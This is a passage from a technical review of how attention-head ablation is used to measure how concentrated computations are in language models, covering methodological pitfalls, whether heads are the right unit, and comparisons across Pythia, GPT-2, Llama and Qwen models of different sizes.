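A more basic mistake is to ablate part of every head when trying to ablate one. Common implementations join the results of a layer's heads into one vector before multiplying by the output matrix. In GPT-2 small, each head occupies 64 of the 768 positions in that vector, and setting those 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication removes the head. After the multiplication, every position contains a mixture of all 12 heads, so setting 64 numbers to zero removes part of each head's contribution.

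Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error while auditing existing code and measured its effects in GPT-2 small. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of four random words, which is a simple form of induction. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads both ways and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The two sets of results were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057 and no overlap between their five most important heads. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, gave a similar result. Any measure of concentration based on the faulty method would therefore reflect the model's coordinates rather than its heads.

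The choice of performance measure also mattered. Log-probability was informative on two tasks where accuracy could miss the effect of ablating a head. GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time on the copying task, so ablating a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers. On a separate arithmetic task it was never right, so its accuracy could not fall.

With the correct method, the ranking of the 144 heads was nearly identical on two halves of the prompts (a rank correlation of 0.974), and the top five heads had far larger effects than randomly drawn heads. Four of the five were in the first two layers, and Huang does not claim that they carry out induction. Ablating them did not reliably affect copying more selectively, compared with arithmetic, than ablating random heads did. Some heads may matter because nearly everything the model does depends on them, and including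 them in heads-to-80% partly measures how fragile the model is in general. Huang used only zero ablation, which may have contributed to this pattern.

### Artefacts of comparing models of different size

Even a correct ablation with a suitable performance measure can produce a false size trend, because larger models usually have more heads. The clearest example is the choice between counting heads and calculating their share of the model's total. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) had to ablate 22 heads to break induction in Pythia 1.4B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B. Induction is therefore more distributed in the larger model by count but more concentrated by fraction, since 22 heads are 5.7% of the smaller model's 384 and 28 are 2.7% of the larger model's 1,024.

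The choice of denominator matters even more for circuits measured in connections between components. Chen and colleagues follow common practice and report circuit size as a share of all connections in the model. The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the same circuit is a much smaller share of a larger model.

Measurement noise also makes the top head look stronger in a model with more heads. Suppose no head has any real effect and each measured effect is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 144 such values will average about 2.6, and the largest of 1,024 about 3.2. Selecting the top head on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another removes this bias.

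*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in research on whether larger models represent the world more alike. Some studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match. How high the best match scores by chance depends on the model, and correcting for this turned a positive trend with model size into a negative one for one family of language models. When the layer was fixed in advance, the correction did not change the trend's sign. Whether a study corrects for chance can therefore change its conclusion, so it should report its results with and without the correction.

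Noise, by contrast, raises the effective number. If one head has an effect of 1 and every other head has no effect, the effective number should be 1. But if measurement error makes each of the other heads appear to have an effect of 0.01 in absolute value, the formula gives 5.8 for a model with 144 heads and 114 for a model with 1,024. The larger model then appears far more distributed, although the computation is the same. Researchers can reduce this error by using more prompts and by treating effects they cannot distinguish from noise as zero.

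*HydraHead* (2026) warns that bf16, a low-precision number format, can give distinct heads the same effect score. A team that runs its large model in bf16 to save memory should therefore run the small one in bf16 too.

Heads also differ in width, even within the Pythia family, so one wide head may do what takes several narrow ones. Models of the same total size can also have different numbers of heads. The two dense one-billion-parameter models that Xu studied have 128 and 256. Reporting the total number of dimensions ablated alongside the number of heads would show whether a difference in concentration comes only from dividing the attention layer into wider heads.

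Every share becomes unstable when a model barely performs the task. An error of 0.05 in the logit difference is 1.4% of a full effect of 3.5, but 50% of a full effect of 0.1. Venkatesh found that Pythia 160M did worse than random guessing on the induction test, yet the paper lists a top-head score of 0.672 for it, close to the 0.766 for Pythia 6.9B. The small model has no working induction rule on this test, so its score can't be used to measure how it distributes one. Shares can also exceed 100%. Ablating one head in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the logit difference on IOI from 0.389 to −0.146, a drop of 137.5%, because the model went from preferring the right name to preferring the wrong one.

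### What to report

Each of these measures has problems on its own, so a comparison of model sizes should report the absolute count of heads, the fraction of heads, and a matched random baseline. The baseline is the average damage, over many random draws, from ablating the same number of heads from the same layers. The made-up results below show why all three are useful.

| | Small model | Large model |
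|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in total | 144 | 1,024 |
| Heads-to-80% | 6 | 12 |
| Fraction of all heads | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Random heads needed for the same damage | 30 | 300 |

The large model uses twice as many heads for the task as the small model, but they make up a smaller part of the model. The important heads are five times as effective as random ones at breaking the task in the small model, and 25 times as effective in the large model. Describing the large model only as "more distributed" is therefore incomplete, because its important heads also stand out more sharply from the rest.

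Xu's experiments show how a baseline changes the interpretation of a head count. In OLMo 1B, ablating five heads in the first layer raised the loss on an induction task by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets of five heads from that layer and 1.78 for all 16. The five heads accounted for essentially all of the layer's contribution. In Pythia 1B, ablating a group of 25 heads caused 72% of the damage caused by ablating all 56 heads in the same seven layers, but random groups of 25 caused 39%. Both results need some caution because Xu drew only five random sets each time. OLMo also got just 1% of the induction examples right before any ablation.

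Studies should report the baseline as an amount of damage, not only in standard deviations. On ordinary text, ablating ten heads in OLMo 1B raised the loss by 1.44, which was 36 standard deviations above the random sets. The five-head result was larger in absolute terms but only 1.8 standard deviations above its baseline. Xu attributes most of this contrast to the random sets, whose effects on ordinary text happened to be very similar to one another.

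## Whether the attention head is the right unit

All of these measures count heads, so they depend on heads being meaningful units. The way a transformer combines its heads gives a reason to doubt that they are. If a model can divide the same computation among its heads in many ways without changing any output, counting them may reveal little about the computation.

### The argument from summed outputs

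The argument has two premises:

1. Because a layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream, later layers and the logits receive only the sum, with no record of which head supplied which part.
2. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction error, which depends only on the logits.

Two sets of weights for a layer's heads give the same prediction error if the heads' outputs have the same sum on every input. Training therefore constrains this sum much more tightly than it constrains each head's contribution to it.

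A little algebra shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern $A_{ij}$. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be their output maps, meaning each head's output matrix multiplied by its value matrix. Together they write

$$\sum_j A_{ij} M_1 x_j + \sum_j A_{ij} M_2 x_j = \sum_j A_{ij} (M_1 + M_2)\, x_j .$$

The right-hand side is what a single head with the output map $M_1 + M_2$ would write. Adding a matrix to $M_1$ and subtracting it from $M_2$ changes both heads but not the sum.

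Rank, the number of independent directions a map can carry, limits this freedom. A head's output map cannot have a higher rank than the head's width, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. If $M_1 + M_2$ has rank 100, producing it takes both heads. If it has rank 64 or less, one head can produce the whole sum, or the two can split it in any proportion.

The table shows how such sharing affects the measures of concentration, assuming that ablating a head reduces performance in proportion to the head's share.

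| Share of head 1 | Share of head 2 | Effective number | Heads-to-80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

All four models give identical outputs on every input, so no test of the intact models' behaviour could tell them apart.

The argument has two weak points. First, the algebra is exact only when the attention patterns are identical, and each head computes its own pattern with its own softmax. Second, factors other than prediction error also influence the weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it should favour merging two heads with the same pattern, since they need two sets of query and key weights to produce it. Dropout should favour spreading the work, because random disruptions to several heads partly average out.

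The prediction is therefore only that the division among heads *may* vary with the training seed while the function stays the same. Gradient descent could still reach the same division every time. Two findings fit the prediction. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream is comparatively stable across refits, unlike the heads of the middle layers. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports the routes by which information travels between token positions in three training runs of one transformer. The three circuits contained 18 different routes, 17 of which appeared in all three. A route is defined without specifying which head carries the information, so the routes should be stable if only the division among heads is free to vary.

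### Transformers trained on known processes

The argument is hard to test on a language model because nobody has a full list of the computations the model performs. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data from a process they specified.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the combined output of five small random processes, or factors. At every step, each factor emitted one of three or four symbols, and the transformer saw only a single token, one of 432, that stood for the combination. Tracking all five factors jointly takes 242 dimensions, but tracking them separately takes only 10 in total. The trained transformers used about 10 and represented each factor in its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. Models with a 480-dimensional residual stream gave similar results, although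 they had room for the joint representation.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 paper, found that transformers trained on factored processes need not devote one head to each factor, even when the residual stream keeps the factors separate. Some heads specialised in one factor, some handled a single factor together, and some contributed to several. The theory fixed only the heads' total contribution to each factor, because their outputs are summed. The arrangement depended on the spectrum of the process, the number of heads available and the course of training.

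The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the process's transition matrix. They determine how quickly an earlier token's influence fades and whether it changes sign along the way. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains why the spectrum affects the number of heads. The process in the paper has three hidden states, and at every step it moves from its current state to each of the other two with probability $x$. A token $n$ steps back should then shift the prediction in proportion to $(1-3x)^n$.

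With $x = 0.15$, the values are 0.55, 0.30, 0.17 and so on. One head can produce them with attention weights that shrink with distance. With $x = 0.5$, the process changes state at every step, so evidence that it was in state 1 one step ago counts against state 1 now, but the same evidence from two steps ago counts in favour. The values are −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. One head cannot produce these alternating signs because attention weights can't be negative.

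Piotrowski and colleagues trained single-head transformers on processes with a negative eigenvalue, and these models represented the process incompletely and predicted worse than models with two heads. The two-head models converged on the expected solution, in which the heads write in opposite directions, one supplying the positive terms and the other the negative ones. The update is a single simple rule, but it takes two heads because attention weights cannot be negative.

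Even here, the theory fixes only the combined result. At two steps back, contributions of 0.25 and 0 would do, and so would 0.35 and −0.10. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces a measure called *effective subspace attention* that recovers this combined result. It combines the heads' attention patterns with what their value and output matrices carry into a factor's subspace. In the simplest case, where a single number $m_h$ describes how strongly head $h$ passes on a factor's signal, a measure of this kind is

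$$E_{ij} = \sum_h m_h A^{(h)}_{ij}.$$

Unlike an ordinary attention weight, $E_{ij}$ can be negative. In the example with $x = 0.5$, it would equal −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125 however the two heads divided the work. It can therefore reveal an exact computation even when each head's attention pattern looks meaningless by itself. A researcher could use it to check that a small and a large model perform the same total computation before comparing how they divide it. However, the researcher has to know which subspace to measure. The theory specifies the subspace for an artificial process, but in a language model the researcher would have to find it.

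Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, mathematically analysed a simplified model of how heads come to differ during training. At first, the heads do not specialise. Different heads then align with different signals, one after another. Since the heads of a layer start out statistically alike, small random differences between them at that point presumably decide which head takes which role.

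### Computations that span several heads

Experiments with artificial processes show that a transformer can spread one computation over several heads, but it is less settled whether language models do so. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the elementary operations of an attention layer *attention units*. Each unit attends between certain kinds of token and moves an interpretable piece of information. Under the paper's hypothesis of *attention superposition*, a unit may be spread over several heads, and a head may contain parts of several units. The idea comes from research on neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things because a network represents more features than it has neurons.

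They list three kinds of evidence:

- Some heads do several jobs. Heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" also help with acronyms and copying.
- Most heads have no obvious function. An earlier attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them.
- Earlier studies found interpretable features in attention outputs to which several heads contributed jointly.

The second item is weak evidence, because a head may have a clear function that nobody has recognised yet.

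He and colleagues found the units by training a replacement for each attention layer that takes the same input and reproduces the same output. In Pythia 160M, the replacement has about 6,000 much simpler heads in place of a layer's original 12. Each simple head can write in only one direction, and only 64 of them are active at any token. About a quarter of the learned units were spread over several of the original heads. One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and its work is divided almost equally between two induction heads, heads 0 and 7 of layer 5.

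Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, suspect that some behaviours in large language models are in superposition across heads, but report no confirmed example. For that, they want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The "you" unit doesn't seem to meet this higher standard, because both of its heads are recognisable induction heads. But it does show that two heads can share a very narrow function, which is enough to affect a count of heads.

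Previous-token attention is a better-tested case of sharing. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and aims for the model to need only a few of them on any one input. It treats the query weights of all heads in a layer as one matrix, so a subcomponent can span several heads, and most of those in the attention layers did.

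By the usual test, head 1 in layer 1 is this model's one clear previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token to some extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that act across many of these heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect. The same query subcomponent pairs with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks in several heads.

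The heads share a way of choosing where to attend, but they seem to move different information. They read from largely separate parts of the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence for this weak, but suggest that the model may be moving more information from the previous token than one head could read. The combined output map in the algebra above would then have too high a rank for a single head. The sharing would be necessary, rather than redundant or an arbitrary split of a job that one head could do.

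*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) reports that shuffling the query-key matrices among induction heads did not significantly reduce the probability of the right prediction, which suggests that these heads find matches in much the same way. Accuracy changed drastically, however, when a low-dimensional subspace shared by the heads was removed from the attention calculation. Here too, the shared subspace may be a better unit than any of the heads that use it.

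### Several computations within one head

Heads can also be too large a unit. Luger and colleagues examined an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had studied for its role in measuring the width of a line of text. They found that it has three unrelated behaviours. It attends from one newline to an earlier one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to its first digit ("1776" enters the model as "1" and "776"). The head's internal activations formed a separate cluster for each behaviour.

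An attention head can do several jobs without superposition. A neuron writes in a single direction, so when it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write in many directions, so it can keep its jobs separate without relying on other heads.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, analyzed the heads of GPT-2 small with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into orthogonal directions ranked by strength. They searched for the smallest set of directions that would preserve the model's predictions on the IOI task. They could discard about 91% of the directions, though accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. In head 6 of layer 9, one of the name movers, one direction separated names from actions such as "went" and "gave". Another responded strongly to names, often more so at their first mention, and a third marked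 the first token of the text.

These directions may be less independent than they look. Telling names from actions and picking out names could both be steps in finding the right name. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, without formal justification, that singular directions correspond to meaningful functions, and that they have not fully established what each direction causes. Singular value decomposition produces orthogonal directions from any matrix, whether or not the model uses them separately. A head could also have more functions than directions. According to *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), a head can combine a few directions at a time and so recognise more kinds of match than its rank would suggest.

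A small and a large model can each have a heads-to-80% of 1 for a task and still use very different amounts of that one head. The task may occupy most of a narrow head in the small model and a few directions of a wide head in the large one.

### The case for counting heads

Because the outputs of attention heads are summed, the same work could be divided among them in other ways, but a trained model has one particular division. If ablating one head destroys a behaviour and ablating others does not, the behaviour depends on that head in that model, even if an equivalent model could have used two heads.

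The boundaries between heads are not entirely arbitrary, because each head applies its own softmax. Researchers can mix the coordinates within a head's queries and keys without changing its attention pattern, but they can't do this across two heads with different patterns. A head is the smallest part of a standard transformer with its own attention pattern, so it is a natural unit for any computation that needs exactly one attention pattern.

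Induction is the best example of a computation for which the head is a suitable unit. He and colleagues regard it as a privileged case that mostly sits in a single head, and Luger and colleagues call induction heads a clean case for their method. The looser versions that Luger and colleagues found in later layers follow the same scheme. One of these heads matches vowel sounds instead of words, so it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

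Some heads that look uninterpretable may just be hard to interpret. Luger and colleagues studied a head whose attention between places and people made little sense on ordinary text. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing four cities from a named country and one from abroad. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. They don't claim to understand the whole head, but they could see this behaviour without splitting the head into smaller units.

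Ablation gives mixed evidence on whether the head is the right unit. Ablating Xu's five heads in OLMo 1B damaged induction more than ablating random heads did, but the heads most important for copying in Huang's study were not reliably specific to copying. An ablation effect is good evidence that a head is a useful unit when it is specific to the task, not merely large.

Units smaller than a head may divide a behaviour too finely. The simple heads of He and colleagues include separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. Luger and colleagues object that methods of this kind split up induction because each unit can write in only one direction, although induction may be better understood as one behaviour. Induction performed entirely by one head would count as widely distributed when measured in these units. A claim about concentration therefore needs a stated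 unit, and a comparison between models has to use the same unit for both.

### When one head is enough

He et al. ask why some attention units, such as induction, sit mostly in one head while others are spread across several, and leave the question open. The evidence so far suggests that the answer depends on several conditions.

For the attention head to be the right unit, a computation should need only one attention pattern and no negative attention weights. Induction meets this condition because the head attends to one kind of position and copies what it finds there, but the alternating process of Piotrowski and colleagues does not. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* reports that models tend to spread a computation over several heads when the answer is a nonlinear function of several earlier tokens, because the heads can correct one another's contributions.

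The number of heads a task needs also depends on what follows the attention layer. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) cites the example of computing whether exactly one of two bits is 1. A single head cannot do this if its output goes only to a linear classifier. If the output goes to a neural network instead, one head is enough for almost any function, provided that the head is wide enough or its numbers are precise enough. A model with more capable MLPs might therefore need fewer heads for the same task.

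The model also needs enough heads to go round. With few heads and many computations, some heads will have to serve several purposes.

Finally, the information to be moved has to fit within the head's rank. Induction meets this condition less well, since copying any word in the vocabulary can use many directions, which may be one reason models often have several induction heads. Previous-token attention needs only one pattern but may carry too much information for one head. If so, models with wider heads should need fewer heads for it, and Pythia 1B, whose heads are wider than Pythia 410M's, might concentrate it in fewer heads.

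## How concentration in heads changes with model size

Published comparisons differ on whether larger language models use more or fewer attention heads for a task. The answer varies with the task, the measure and the model family, and researchers have usually had only one training run per size.

### Circuit size in Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four tasks that are simple enough for small models:

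- **Indirect object identification (IOI).**
- **Greater-than.** The model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Subject-verb agreement.** The model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is".
- **Gendered pronouns.** The model refers back to Paul with "he", not "she".

Their circuits consist of heads, MLPs and the connections between them. Ablating each connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much each one matters. They then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from a corrupted input.

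Larger models had larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues counted the heads and MLPs in each circuit, averaged the count over checkpoints, and correlated it with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and for agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because Pythia has only six sizes in this range. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result is significant. The averages also include early checkpoints, when the models could barely do the tasks and the circuits meant little. The 70M model never learned IOI.

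The correlations also don't show whether circuits grow as fast as the models do. Pythia 2.8B has about twenty times as many heads and MLPs as Pythia 70M.

The algorithm for IOI changed much less than the circuit size. In Pythia 160M, name-mover heads copy the right name, as in GPT-2 small, and copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how well the steps of this circuit explain the larger models' behaviour. The name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect, and the earlier steps generally for more than half. Unlike Pythia 160M, the larger models used duplicate-token heads.

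Individual heads changed roles within a single training run, while performance stayed steady. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 9 of layer 5 was the main *successor head*, a head that continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday". It lost this role towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 took it on.

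Circuit sizes also fluctuated during training, with no clear pattern by task or model, so the size measured at the final checkpoint depends partly on when training stopped. Circuit membership was usually more stable in larger models, so the final checkpoint is probably less representative for small models. Averaging over late checkpoints would help, but it cannot replace retraining with different seeds, because all checkpoints of a run share the same initial weights and data order.

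### Heads for and against the right answer

A larger circuit may contain more heads that support the right answer, more heads that oppose it, or both. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, separated these two groups in Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B. Function-vector heads carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. This size comparison comes closest to testing how a model spreads a rule over its heads, because the models have to infer a rule from examples.

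Each prompt contains four pairs of digits from 0 to 7, each labelled A or B, and a fifth pair for the model to label. In the hierarchical task, the label depends on a simple comparison, such as whether the two digits add up to more than 7. In the modular task, it depends on whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

To find the relevant heads, Wang kept the fifth pair fixed and changed the rule behind the examples, which shifts the model's preference between the labels. A head's effect is the share of this shift that comes from changing only the head's direct contribution to the output. *Writers* have an effect of at least 5% towards the right label, and *cancellers* at least 5% against it. Wang then zero-ablated each group on 500 new prompts. The last three columns of the table show how this changed the right label's log-probability advantage.

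| Task | Model | Writers | Cancellers | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 410M | 8 | 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Hierarchical | 1B | 9 | 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Hierarchical | 1.4B | 10 | 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Modular | 410M | 8 | 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Modular | 1B | 8 | 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| Modular | 1.4B | 11 | 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

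The number of heads hardly changes with size, although the 1.4B model has slightly more writers. The effective number of writers, calculated from the effects Wang lists for each head, has no steady trend. On the modular task it is 6.4 at 410M, 5.6 at 1B and 7.9 at 1.4B, and the strongest writer supplies 22% to 25% of the writers' total effect at every size.

The balance between the two groups changes more with model size. On both tasks, the cancellers offset more of the writers' effect in Pythia 410M than in the two larger models. On the hierarchical task, the two groups cancel almost exactly in Pythia 410M, so a researcher who ablated all 14 heads together might conclude that the heads do nothing.

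Ablating the modular writers does the most damage in Pythia 1B, possibly because that model has fewer and wider heads than Pythia 410M. Each model has eight modular writers, but they make up 6% of the heads in Pythia 1B and 2% in Pythia 410M.

Wang also ranked each model's heads by the absolute size of their effect under mean ablation, which could hide the distinction between writers and cancellers. On the hierarchical task, the top 20 heads of the three models included 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular task, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. Comparisons that start from the "most important" heads may therefore concern writers in one case and cancellers in another.

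The study's main weakness is that these models can hardly do the tasks, choosing the right label only 55% to 61% of the time. If every pair of digits and every rule is equally likely, always giving the more common label would be right about 61% of the time on the hierarchical task and 71% on the modular task. Some writers may therefore carry a preference for one label as well as information about the rule. The accuracy results are also a reason for caution, because zero-ablating the modular writers in Pythia 1B cut its accuracy from 55% to 31%, but mean-ablating them raised it to 63%.

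Wang also repeated the group ablations on five other sets of test prompts, and the two groups kept their opposite effects. This tests whether the result depends on the analysis seed, but not whether it depends on the training seed.

The type of head that matters may also change with model size. Wang cites Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who compared twelve models and found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning from examples in the prompt, especially in larger models. Researchers who ablated only induction heads on such tasks could mistake a shift to another type of head for greater redundancy.

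### Induction in GPT-2 and Pythia

Copying a repeated sequence tests induction more directly. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026) gave models 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is how much lower the model's loss is on the copy than on the original tokens.

Wang first mean-ablated the five heads with the strongest induction attention pattern, then tested larger groups, which Wang calls communities. Wang found these by comparing the directions each head writes to in the residual stream with the directions later heads read from, and grouping heads with strong connections. The table shows how much of the induction gain disappeared after ablating the five heads, the community containing most of them, or the rest of that community.

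| Model | Heads in total | Loss of gain without the five heads | Heads in the community | Loss without the rest of the community | Loss without the whole community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 30 | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% | 47 | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% | 184 | 102.0% | 108.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 60.0% | 25 | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 443 | 96.9% | 97.1% |

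In both families, ablating five heads does less damage to the larger model. Wang attributes this to other heads compensating. Such redundancy can be strong. In GPT-2 small, ablating the main previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and ablating 24 other heads in the same community destroyed 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, although the five strongest induction heads were still intact.

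These results are the best evidence that induction becomes more redundant with size, but they do not show how heads-to-80% changes. Wang chose the five heads by their attention patterns, and in a larger model the heads with the clearest patterns may not have the largest effect. Five heads are also 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% of those in GPT-2 large.

The community sizes are harder to interpret. The community in Pythia 2.8B contains 443 heads, or 43% of the model's total. Ablating the same number of heads outside it destroyed only 2.9% of the gain, so the heads that matter for induction are mostly inside. But ablating a control set that included about half of the community destroyed 90.5%, so many of the 443 heads may be unnecessary. In GPT-2 large, ablating the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the damage went well beyond induction.

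The two model families differ too much for size alone to explain how concentrated the computation is. Pythia 2.8B has more heads than GPT-2 medium but depends far more on its top five.

Pythia 160M has a large induction gain here, although Venkatesh found it worse than random guessing on another induction test. Its loss fell from 24.6 nats on the first block of random tokens to 7.3 when the block was repeated, while uniform guessing would give about 10.8 on both. Repetition clearly helps, but the model predicts random tokens so badly without it that a weaker cue may not bring it up to the level of guessing. Whether the model counts as having an induction rule, and whether it belongs in a comparison of sizes, depends on the test.

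Induction looks similarly concentrated at every size when the unit is a direction in the residual stream. In Wang's experiments on six models from GPT-2 small to Pythia 6.9B, removing two directions from the stream at every layer destroyed 82% to 96% of the gain, while removing two random directions destroyed at most 3%. In the Pythia models, removing the two directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats, so they are essential to much more than induction in those models.

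### Five heads in Llama and Qwen

Bair, Xu and colleagues (*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that larger models tend to localise capabilities more. They studied three Llama and three Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. To avoid testing every head separately, they zero-ablated many random sets of heads, recorded the accuracy each time, and fitted a regression to estimate each head's contribution. The regression assumes that few heads matter and that their effects add up, so it could miss heads that can substitute for one another.

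They then ablated the top five heads for each task, excluding *universal heads*, whose ablation damages many tasks at once. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 22.8 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 31.7 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
| Writing code | 6.9 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
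| Swearing | 73.0 | 36.0 | 80.0 | 21.8 | 61.2 | 32.6 |
| Rhyming | 32.7 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 30.1 |

These numbers give limited support to the claim. The effect grows steadily with model size for code in Llama and for rhyming in Qwen. For maths, it grows between Llama 1B and 3B. For rhyming in Llama, it shrinks steadily as size increases. In Qwen, the 7B model is the most vulnerable on maths and swearing, and the 3B model is the most vulnerable on code.

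Drops measured in percentage points can also be larger for models that start with high accuracy, since a model that solves 30% of the problems cannot lose 40 points. Some of the differences are no larger than the variation between searches. For swearing, three searches with different seeds gave a standard deviation of 25 points in Llama 1B and about 30 in Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. These were analysis seeds, because each model's searches all used the same trained weights.

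Bair and colleagues found the clearest difference by size on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where the larger model was less concentrated. In Llama 1B and 3B, all three subjects depended mostly on the same one or two heads. Ablating one of these heads reduced accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing. It did the same on MMLU, a general knowledge test in a similar format, but left other language abilities intact. Llama 8B had no such head, and none of their methods found a small set of heads whose removal caused a large drop in accuracy.

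Bair and colleagues suggest that the shared heads in the small models handle the questions' format rather than the knowledge needed to answer them. If so, Llama 1B and 8B may answer these questions by different algorithms, so a difference in how many heads they use may not be purely a difference in concentration.

### Grouped query attention

The models Bair and colleagues studied all use grouped-query attention, while Pythia uses standard multi-head attention. Venkatesh argues that this difference affects concentration more than model size does.

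In grouped query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix but keep separate query matrices. They can attend to different positions, but the information available at each position is the same for all of them. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n_{\text{kv}}$ key-value heads, each key-value head serves

$$r = h / n_{\text{kv}}$$

query heads, and query head $i$ uses key-value head $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads per layer. Query heads 0 to 5 therefore share one key-value head, and query heads 6 to 11 share the other. The purpose is to save memory. A model that generates text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and sharing them reduces this store by a factor of $r$.

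Venkatesh measured heads-to-80% in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models on IOI, induction and factual recall (completing sentences such as "The capital of France is"). The last column uses only facts that all three models in a family can recall.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts this model knows | Facts all three models know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
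| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

In Pythia, the number of heads needed shows no consistent trend with model size. Induction takes slightly more heads at 6.9B than at 1.4B, and the 160M model fails the induction test. IOI takes five heads, then two, then three as model size increases. The IOI differences are small, and the models do not perform the task confidently. Their average logit difference between the two names was only 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in the original IOI study. Venkatesh also ranked the heads on just 20 sentences.

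On factual recall, whether larger models concentrate the computation in fewer heads depends on which facts are tested. When each model was tested on the facts it knew, the count fell from 135 heads to 4 as model size increased. On the 84 facts that all three models knew, it fell from 135 to 50, then rose to 93. The first comparison tests larger models on harder facts, since Pythia 6.9B knew 357 of the facts and Pythia 160M only 91. A model may only just get its hardest facts right, so that a small disturbance makes it fail.

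### Architecture against size

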